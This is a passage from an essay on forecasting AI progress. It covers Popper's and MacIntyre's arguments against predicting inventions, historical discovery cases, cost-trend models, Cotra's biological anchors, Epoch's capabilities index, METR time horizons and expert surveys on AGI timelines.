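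The argument does not require the world to be random. McDonough traces its second step to Popper's belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, but the computer in the example is deterministic. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish determinism from embedded predictability, which a universe has if something inside it could predict everything that will happen there. A deterministic universe could lack embedded predictability.

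### MacIntyre's wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre gave a simpler version in *After Virtue* (1981), crediting Popper with the idea. One person in the Stone Age predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, a hub and spokes, all turning on an axle, and then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because the speaker has just invented it by describing it.

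MacIntyre calls this "radical conceptual innovation". *Secular Stories Part 3*, in The North American Anglican, describes it as one of four sources of unpredictability he finds in human affairs. The other three are that people can't predict all their own choices, that social life resembles a game between opponents, and that small accidents can have large effects. AI research has all of these. Laboratory heads change their minds about what to fund, rivals hide their plans, and a project may depend on which student happened to join the group.

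MacIntyre (1972), in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences*, had earlier argued from such unpredictability that attempts to construct scientific explanations in the social sciences were bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, replied that if MacIntyre was right, nothing social could be predicted scientifically, and rejected his position. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but traced the unpredictability of many events to people's interpretations of themselves, which are part of the events.

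In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre accepts that people can predict a good deal, and that they need to in order to plan their lives. Popper also limited his claim, writing that his argument "does not refute the possibility of every kind of social prediction". He accepted that economists can predict what will happen under specified conditions.

### Predicting an idea without having it

A forecaster can expect that somebody will make a discovery even if the forecaster doesn't know its content, just as people know tonight that tomorrow's lottery numbers will be announced but not what they will be. Popper's remark that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow applies only to the content, since a forecaster who knew the full content of a discovery would already have made it.

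A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that within ten generations, two people would be able to move a stone that then took ten. This prediction has a deadline and a test, and it doesn't mention axles. The forecaster could have based it on how much sledges had improved in living memory, without inventing anything, though it might have turned out wrong.

Malthus's mistake was to assume, in effect, that nobody would have any more useful ideas about farming. He would have made a better forecast if he had allowed for improvements, even without being able to name any. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against several critics but concludes that Popper's argument itself relies on a weak form of historicism. At the least, the argument matters to forecasters only if knowledge will keep growing and changing history, which is itself a prediction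 about the growth of knowledge.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave an extreme example of predicting a breakthrough without its method. In 1983 he predicted a technological singularity, a point beyond which superhuman intelligence transforms human life. Fisher and Severini report that he was surer of its arrival than of the process that would cause it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". His position is logically consistent, but that is no reason to believe it. Fisher and Severini also cite the systems theorist Graeme Snooks, who accuses Ray Kurzweil of unscientific historicism. Kurzweil believes that a law of accelerating progress has held since the Big Bang, so he is close to Popper's original target, unlike someone who expects chatbots to make fewer mistakes next year.

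The date of a breakthrough can be predictable even when experts get it wrong. In 1989, David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts that only one of the 43 named the right year, 1997. Thirteen named earlier years, 28 named later ones, and one said never. Yet people who extrapolated from two decades of steady progress, as Kurzweil did in 1990, got almost exactly the right answer without needing to know how the winning program would be built.

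In the early 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience that probably all of them would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that a certain number built from √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. MIRI notes that the order was the reverse. The third proof came within a few years and Fermat's in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open. Hilbert had the concepts he needed to state all three problems exactly, but he didn't know what their proofs would require.

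MacIntyre's argument also works best for inventions that are hard to think of but easy to make once conceived, such as the wheel. A fusion power station is much harder to build than to describe, and so are most of the proposals in the AI dispute. LeCun has published his design for a world model, and Sutton has explained what a continually learning agent should do. Nobody needs to predict these ideas any more, and whether they will work on a large scale is an ordinary experimental question.

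### Missing elements and a missing particle

Scientists have sometimes predicted many of a discovery's details before it was made. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict three undiscovered elements, and he estimated their properties from those of their neighbors. One gap lay between silicon, with an atomic weight of 28, and tin, with 118. The average of the two is 73, and Mendeleev, who also used other neighbors, predicted an atomic weight of 72 and a density of 5.5. When Clemens Winkler isolated germanium in 1886, it closely matched the prediction. The modern values are 72.6 and 5.3.

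The Higgs boson took longer to find. In 1964 Peter Higgs and others worked out how certain particles could have mass, and Higgs noted that the mechanism implied a new particle. The theory that physicists later built on this work fixed the particle's spin and how strongly it should interact with others, but not its mass. They searched for decades and found it at the CERN laboratory in 2012, with a mass about 133 times that of a proton.

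Mendeleev and Higgs could predict discoveries because their theories already explained a great deal and had a specific gap. Their success doesn't extend to predicting changes in the theory itself. Mendeleev's table had no column for the noble gases, and when chemists found argon, the first of them, in the 1890s, he suspected it was a form of nitrogen.

AI has no equivalent of the periodic table, which let Mendeleev predict what germanium would be like before anyone had discovered it. Cremer and Whittlestone's map of missing abilities is somewhat similar, but experts don't agree on where its gaps are. Scaling laws come closer, since they predict a measurable property of models that nobody has built, but that property is only prediction error, not a fuller description of what the models would be like.

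### Ideas that several people had at once

In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Darwin and Wallace independently thought of natural selection, and three groups published versions of the Higgs mechanism in 1964. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 such cases in a 1922 article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* If several people independently reach the same idea within a few years, the conditions for it were presumably in place, and an observer who understood those conditions could have predicted that somebody would have it soon.

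The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in the 1960s that chance alone could produce many simultaneous discoveries. If a thousand blindfolded men each reach for a random apple on a tree that holds a thousand, the chance that all of them miss a particular apple is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. If each apple is a possible discovery, then on average about 368 are never made, 368 are made once and 264 are made two or more times. Simultaneous discovery is therefore weak evidence that any particular idea was inevitable.

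But the model is more encouraging for forecasters when a field is crowded. With five thousand men, only about seven apples remain untouched. AI now has so many researchers that someone will probably soon discover any idea within reach. The comparison is limited because nobody can count the ideas within reach, and researchers don't choose among them at random. They tend to crowd into areas where somebody has just made a discovery.

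The history of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each parameter of a neural network should change, is consistent with both points. Paul Werbos described its use for neural networks in 1974, and several others arrived at it independently in the mid-1980s. A forecaster could reasonably have expected somebody to find a way to train networks with many layers, but it would have been much harder to foresee that the method's most famous success would not come until 2012.

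### What researchers expected in 2012, 2017 and 2020

That success was AlexNet's victory in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and had five guesses at each. The best error rate had been 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, so a forecaster extending the trend would have expected about 24% in 2012. AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up, which was not a neural network, had 26.2%.

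AlexNet surprised most computer-vision researchers, although anyone in the field could have described it in advance. LeCun had trained similar networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, and in 2011 a Swiss group that included Dan Cireșan had run them on graphics processors and beaten people at recognizing traffic signs. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto thought AlexNet was worth building. Most of their colleagues knew about neural networks but had decided that other methods were better.

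The transformer fits Popper's argument more closely. By 2017, several groups wanted to replace recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and so can't make full use of processors that do many calculations at once. In May that year, Facebook researchers published a translation system based on convolution. A month later, Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, mostly at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. Their transformer relied on attention, which calculates how much each word should draw on every other word. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced attention for translation in 2014, but as an addition to a recurrent network.

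A well-informed forecaster in 2016 could have predicted that something faster to train would soon replace recurrent networks in translation, but predicting the transformer itself would have required designing it. Even its inventors didn't foresee most of what it would do. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced it, reports better translations and describes plans to try images, audio and video, but it doesn't mention chatbots or computer programming.

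GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, contained hardly any new ideas. It was essentially the previous year's GPT-2 with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Yet it learned surprisingly well from a few examples placed in its input, without any change to its parameters. Its prediction error had fallen roughly as Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law predicted, but its abilities had grown less smoothly. A version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right only about half the time and usually failed at harder arithmetic. The full version, with 175 billion, almost always got two-digit sums right and usually got three-digit ones right too.

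Some people predicted part of this. GPT-2 had already done a few tasks without special training, though mostly badly, and OpenAI expected enough from a larger model to pay for it. Others were far off, since Cremer's list of possible limits still included trouble with grammatical sentences.

The impossibility of describing a new idea in advance was therefore a serious obstacle in only one of the three cases. In 2012 and 2020 the idea already existed, and the uncertainty was about how well it would work at a larger scale. That uncertainty can still be very large. In 2017 Hinton also had high hopes for capsule networks, a design meant to track how the parts of an object fit together, but they never replaced the networks he was criticizing.

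### Methods nobody has thought of

Popper and MacIntyre's argument remains strong against anyone who claims to have listed all the possible methods. Suppose someone in 2016 had forecast which kind of network would lead in translation by 2020, giving 50% to recurrent, 30% to convolutional and 20% to something else. The forecast would have been sensible, and "something else" would have turned out to be right. But no one could have worked out from the 20% how the new network would work, what hardware would suit it or what else it would be good for. Closer study of recurrent and convolutional networks could not have produced the 20% figure either. The best guide would have been how often earlier winners had come from outside such lists.

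A forecaster's list of questions can also be incomplete. A passage quoted in First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* gives the example of the ancient Romans, who had no concept of an electronic computer and so could not predict its effects on society. A forecaster in 2010 could have predicted that machines would translate better, but would probably not have thought to ask how much a language model's score at video games would depend on its harness.

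Popper's argument doesn't affect Brockman's claim that text models will reach AGI or LeCun's claim that scaling them will never be enough, because both are about a method that already exists. But LeCun's claim that human-level intelligence requires a world model and Marcus's claim that trustworthy AI requires explicit knowledge are open to it, because they cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Today in Science History reproduces a warning that nobody can be sure which concepts future science "will or will not use".

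Physicists can sometimes make claims of this kind safely. They reject every perpetual-motion machine, including designs nobody has drawn, because each would violate the conservation of energy or another law of thermodynamics. LeCun and Marcus would need a law of intelligence about as well established, and nobody has found one.

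## The argument that trends can be projected without a theory of intelligence

A field's overall progress may be regular even if nobody can predict its next idea. People who project AI trends hope that the abilities of the best systems will keep rising at a measurable rate, whoever turns out to be right about intelligence.

The argument is most plausible when progress comes from many small contributions. Suppose a field runs 100 independent research projects a year, each with a 10% chance of producing a useful improvement. It can expect 10 improvements, give or take about 3. With 10,000 projects it can expect 1,000, give or take 30, so the typical error falls from 30% to 3%. This averaging fails if one idea matters more than all the others together, or if every project depends on the same thing, such as a supply of chips.

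### The record of 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then chose past dates, forecast later costs from the few years before each date, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

Their model is a random walk with drift. A drunk man walking down a hill gets lower on average, but every stumble changes where his next step starts. For a technology, the equivalent is:

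y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

- y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. A cost that falls by the same percentage every year makes a straight line on this scale.
- μ is the drift, or average yearly change. For solar panels it was −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year.
- n(t) is that year's random shock. K is the typical size of a shock.

The forecast simply extends the average change of recent years. It can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because the estimated drift is slightly off, which matters more with every year. The expected squared error, in units of K², is:

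error(τ) = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

- τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of past yearly changes behind it.
- τ inside the bracket comes from the accumulated shocks, and τ²/m from the error in the drift.
- The fraction in front allows for having to estimate K from the same few years.

With five past changes, the squared error is 2.4 one year ahead and 60 ten years ahead, so the typical error (the square root) is five times as large at ten years as at one. With 33 past changes, the squared error at ten years drops from 60 to 14.

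Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 test forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good years tended to follow good years. A version of the model that allowed for this matched the errors well, without using any information about how people make products such as transistors or beer.

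They also used it to forecast the price of solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their published numbers give a middle forecast of about 15 cents per watt for 2030, with a two-thirds chance that the price is between 5 and 42 cents. They gave about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

The test makes the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at each one's whole record, including the years they were testing forecasts for. They left out nuclear electricity, which got more expensive, but a forecaster in the 1960s wouldn't have known to exclude it. They also forecast only costs, because they had data on costs and could compare them across technologies. Even for costs, it was often hard to find a unit that meant the same thing in every decade. The price of a television set, for example, doesn't show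 how much better sets became. AI's abilities are even harder to measure in a constant unit.

### How often technologies jump

A model of ordinary yearly shocks might miss rare, enormous ones. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked for these in 38 technological trends. She measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. For example, the best explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

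AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, or 1% in a decade, and these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. The true rates are probably lower, because the project started by searching for inventions that people suspected of causing jumps.

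However, a jump worth ten years of progress, rather than a century, would be enough to ruin a ten-year AI forecast. Lasting changes in speed were also common. Fifteen of the 38 trends sharply changed their rate of growth, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that anyone who sees a jump should expect further fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

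Some jumps were predictable for people who watched the right trend. The time needed to send a weapon across the Atlantic fell abruptly in 1957, when an intercontinental missile first flew. But a rocket must travel extremely fast to coast that far, so anyone following the steady growth in rocket range could have predicted the jump.

The two AI trends in the study had no large jumps. Chess programs improved very smoothly, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in image recognition. AlexNet changed how most of the field worked, so a breakthrough in method can produce a fairly small jump in results. This gives some support to projecting trends, although two examples aren't many.

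### Biological anchors

Farmer and Lafond projected the costs of existing technologies, but Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to predict when a technology that had not yet been built would arrive. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore projected an input, computing power. She asked when a laboratory could afford enough of it to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

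Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with living things to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020's algorithms. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes her six reference points and the probability she gave each.

| Reference point | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Network as powerful as a brain, feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
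| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Network as powerful as a brain, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Network as powerful as a brain, feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Feedback here means finding out whether a change to the network made it better or worse. The longer this takes, the more computation is needed to evaluate each change. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to the possibility that all six estimates were much too low.

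Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap between that and the computation a transformative model would need. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, and better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Cotra's forecast gave an 8% chance of a transformative model before 2030 and 47% before 2050.

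Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra was close on prices and spending but far too low on algorithms, whose efficiency grew by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she forecast. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, and had said she had researched this part least. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the one in that study. Effective compute, which combines raw computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a successor to her model in 2023, had both expected about 3.6-fold.

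The assumed growth rate of effective compute can move the forecast date by a decade. Going from GPT-3 to the most heavily weighted reference point requires 3 × 10^11 times as much effective compute, which takes 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 11 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth to slow down. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* put recent evidence into Davidson's model, which moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to 2030.

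Cotra's known mistake was thus in a measurable trend rather than in her idea of intelligence, but nobody has tested that idea yet. Her model assumes that training one giant network with some brain-like quantity of computation is enough. LeCun would reject this assumption however accurate the trends were. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's model or Davidson's.

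### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also charts abilities directly. A single benchmark is a poor chart, because scores stay near zero, climb quickly and then stop near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, much as examiners can compare students who took different tests. It fits a curve of this kind:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

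- C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale.
- s sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases.

Suppose a benchmark has D = 150 and s = 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 167 scores 85%, and one at 184 scores 97%. Each step is 17 points of capability, but the second raises the score much less than the first because the benchmark is nearly saturated. The index can continue in a straight line as long as harder benchmarks are available.

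Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend projected a best score of about 166 for September 2026. Astra scored 167 that month, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A forecaster could have come within about a point of that score without knowing anything about how OpenAI built Astra.

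The same kind of forecast made in early 2024 would have been much less accurate. Progress before April 2024 was a little over half as fast, at about 8 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 gives about 154 for September 2026, barely above what GPT-5 had reached a year earlier. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so a new method may well have changed the trend.

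The index also has no defined endpoint. Ten more years at 15 points a year would take the best score to about 317, and nobody knows what a model with that score could do.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates it in four steps.

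1. It collects tasks, mostly in software, that range from very short to many hours long.
2. It has skilled people do them and records how long they take.
3. It gives the same tasks to a model, with several attempts at each.
4. It fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in five minutes, but it fails about half of them.

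METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

A task that needs a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, shows how much the choice of doubling time matters. It is 13.9 times as long as a 12-hour task, a difference of 3.8 doublings (2^3.8 ≈ 13.9). Those doublings take 338 days at 89 days each, or 745 days at 196 days each. The table extends both projections further, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

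| Starting from 12 hours in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long task | 11 months | About 25 months |
| Task that takes ten working years | 2.6 years | 5.7 years |
| Horizon after ten years | 13 billion working years | 2,400 working years |

After ten years the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than five million, although both come from the same chart. The difference matters less for predicting whether AI will pass a fixed milestone. On either line, by the end of 2031 a model would complete half of all tasks that take a person ten working years. A forecaster with that target and a deadline of 2036 needs to decide whether either line will continue, but doesn't need to choose between them.

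There are good arguments for projecting from the longer record and for projecting from the recent one. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of data, which favors the longer record. But Grace found that technologies often change speed and then continue at the new speed, which favors the recent one. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software forecasts she had made on January 14 already felt "much too conservative".

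*METR time horizons now 10x year* fits another trend line to METR's data. It estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 110 days, and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Laboratories have been using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. That share can rise from 1% to 10%, and perhaps to 50%, but not much further. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts slower growth in computing power itself.

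Even the slower line is steeper than anything in Farmer and Lafond's data, where the fastest improver, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months. Technologies that improved faster in their data also had larger shocks. If that relationship extended to METR's horizon, a ten-year forecast based on seven years of data would typically be off by a factor of about 400 in either direction. This calculation extrapolates well beyond the data, but it is a better guide than treating the line as exact.

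The horizon also depends on the kind of task and the success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas, but perhaps only hours or days at 90% reliability. The 50% horizon matters to an employer who can test the result and throw away failures, but a hospital that can't do that will care about the 90% horizon.

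Forecasters can project the trend without a theory of intelligence, but they need one to decide how long a horizon counts as AGI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters at AI Futures guess that AI will seriously start to improve itself when its horizon is somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives more weight to coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up programming, partly because it is clearer how much uplift would correspond to a fully automated programmer. Chollet could answer that no horizon is long enough if the tasks resemble the training data.

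### Running out of long tasks

METR can no longer measure the best models well. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could conclude only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours.

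Longer tasks take a lot of work to create. Timing three people on each of 100 month-long tasks would take about 50,000 hours, or 25 person-years. By the time METR finished, the tasks might be too easy for new AI models.

Small measurement errors matter less than the choice of line. A correction METR made in March 2026 reduced recent estimates by up to 20%. Even if the true starting point were 20% below 12 hours, AI would reach month-long tasks only 29 to 63 days later. But the data ends just where the two lines begin to separate. A horizon of "at least 16 hours" in March fits both, so it can't show which one AI followed during the rest of 2026.

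### From training error to abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's training error, but most people want to know what the model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. The paper called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores.

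Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right is p, and the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^10.

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
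|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises steadily from 50% to 80% while the right column barely changes, and then the right column rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that giving partial credit made many sudden improvements look gradual. A forecaster who measured small models' accuracy on individual digits could therefore have predicted when larger models would start getting whole answers right.

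The jumps still matter under their explanation. A bank can't use a payment with nine correct digits and one wrong, so it would notice the sudden rise in fully correct answers. Some jumps also appear on smooth measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance, even by these measures, until their training error fell below a certain threshold.

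The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But on another test, which asked whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had got worse as they grew. GPT-4 did very well on that test, although extending the trend would have predicted a poor result.

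Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on one task, because different abilities can jump at different times. This helps explain why the ECI can rise smoothly even when individual abilities don't. It is therefore safer to forecast how good AI will be overall than when it will be able to do one particular thing, such as write a good novel.

### AI that does AI research

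All these projections assume that the drivers of progress will continue at a similar pace. If AI systems take over AI research, they could speed up the development of their successors, and a straight-line projection would then underestimate progress.

Anthropic and OpenAI say that AI already does some of their research and development. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while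 people still set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A large share of the work doesn't necessarily mean much faster progress. If AI speeds up a fraction f of a project by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, the project as a whole speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly, the project would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, so most of the acceleration comes as the automated share approaches 100%. The formula leaves out the possibility that better AI might also choose better experiments, but researchers still have to wait for chips to run them.

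Evidence published in September 2026 suggests that the effect is still modest. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) covers a software study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't grow to match.

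Growth in ECI scores hasn't sped up much either. The best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, compared with Epoch's long-run estimates of 14 or 15. AI may not be helping research much, or it may be helping a great deal while research gets harder, in which case progress would have slowed without it. A laboratory could tell these explanations apart by limiting a random half of its research teams to last year's models for six months and comparing what the two halves discover.

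## What surveys and forecasting panels say about methods and dates

Someone who distrusts both theories of intelligence and trend lines can survey many experts and combine their answers. LeCun and Brockman can each name a year without agreeing about what intelligence is. The combined answer can also be more accurate than most of the individual ones, because some people guess too early and others too late.

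Suppose each expert's date for AGI is typically 20 years off, and the errors are independent. The average of n experts will then typically be off by 20/√n years, which is 2 years for 100 experts and less than 5 months for 2,778. No survey is that accurate, because experts share sources and assumptions. They read the same papers and try the same chatbots, and if they all overrate the same demonstration, averaging preserves the mistake. When the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

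typical error of the average = 20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.25, the average of 100 experts is typically off by 10.1 years, and the average of 2,778 by 10.0. Nobody knows the true value of ρ for AGI dates, but unless it is close to zero, averaging thousands of experts is only slightly more accurate than averaging a hundred.

### Which methods experts expect to work

The most quoted figure on methods comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. For a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) asked its community how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

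Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* both presented a result about all current approaches as a judgment on language models. The headlines follow from the answers, because anyone who doubts that scaling all current approaches will work must also doubt that scaling language models alone will. But LeCun's world models and Sutton's reinforcement learning are current approaches too, so the 76% figure doesn't show support for either.

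The question also has no deadline, so a respondent could call scaling "very unlikely" to work and still expect a new idea to produce AGI by 2035. It is also unclear what counts as scaling. AAAI worked on the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, as reasoning models were appearing, and respondents might have disagreed about whether these were scaled-up language models or something new.

Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (the study of machines with physical bodies), so the 76% probably describes far fewer than 475 people. AAAI warns of this self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI. Three quarters of those who answered on that theme thought embodiment was important for the future of AI research.

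The answers on reasoning give Marcus's view some support. 61.8% of participants said human-level reasoning would require a minimum of 50% symbolic techniques or more. But there is no obvious way to measure that percentage. A chatbot that uses a calculator to do a sum might be 1% symbolic if judged by its share of the computation, or 100% if judged by which part got the answer right.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled 170 people in 2012 and 2013, at the start of the deep-learning boom. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, which they defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. Fewer people chose the ingredients of what is now called scaling, with 40% choosing neural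 networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. A third chose methods that were still completely unknown.

Müller and Bostrom had expected that people who favored a particular approach might also give distinctive dates. For example, those who thought a machine needs a body might expect a longer wait. Müller and Bostrom found no such correlation. With a sample of 170, the survey could easily have missed a modest one, but the result suggests that experts' theories of intelligence were a poor guide to when they expected machine intelligence to arrive.

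In a small poll from October 2026, views on methods and dates diverge even more sharply. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a survey of 103 published researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Just over 52% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods were enough, and 26% said they might be. Yet 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Since that 66% and the 52% who said a breakthrough was needed add up to 118%, at least 18% of respondents must think both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it is already here or at most five years away.

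The fall from AAAI's 76% to 52% doesn't show that researchers have warmed to current methods, because the questions and samples were different.

### Dates from 2012 to 2026

Most of the evidence on dates comes from surveys that AI Impacts, a research group, has run since 2016. It has kept the questions nearly identical, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, so changes in the answers are more informative than differences between unrelated surveys. The latest survey went out in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new figures alongside the earlier ones.

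The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also surveys superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasts. The panel's AGI dates come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time. The Metaculus dates come from its list of AGI questions as of July 2026.

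| Survey | People | What machines must do | Even odds by | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 10% by 2022, 90% by 2075 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 10% by 2025 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | Same | 2060 | Every occupation: 2164 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 | Same | 2047 | 10% by 2027; every occupation: 2116 |
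| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | Same | 2042 | Every occupation: 2098 |
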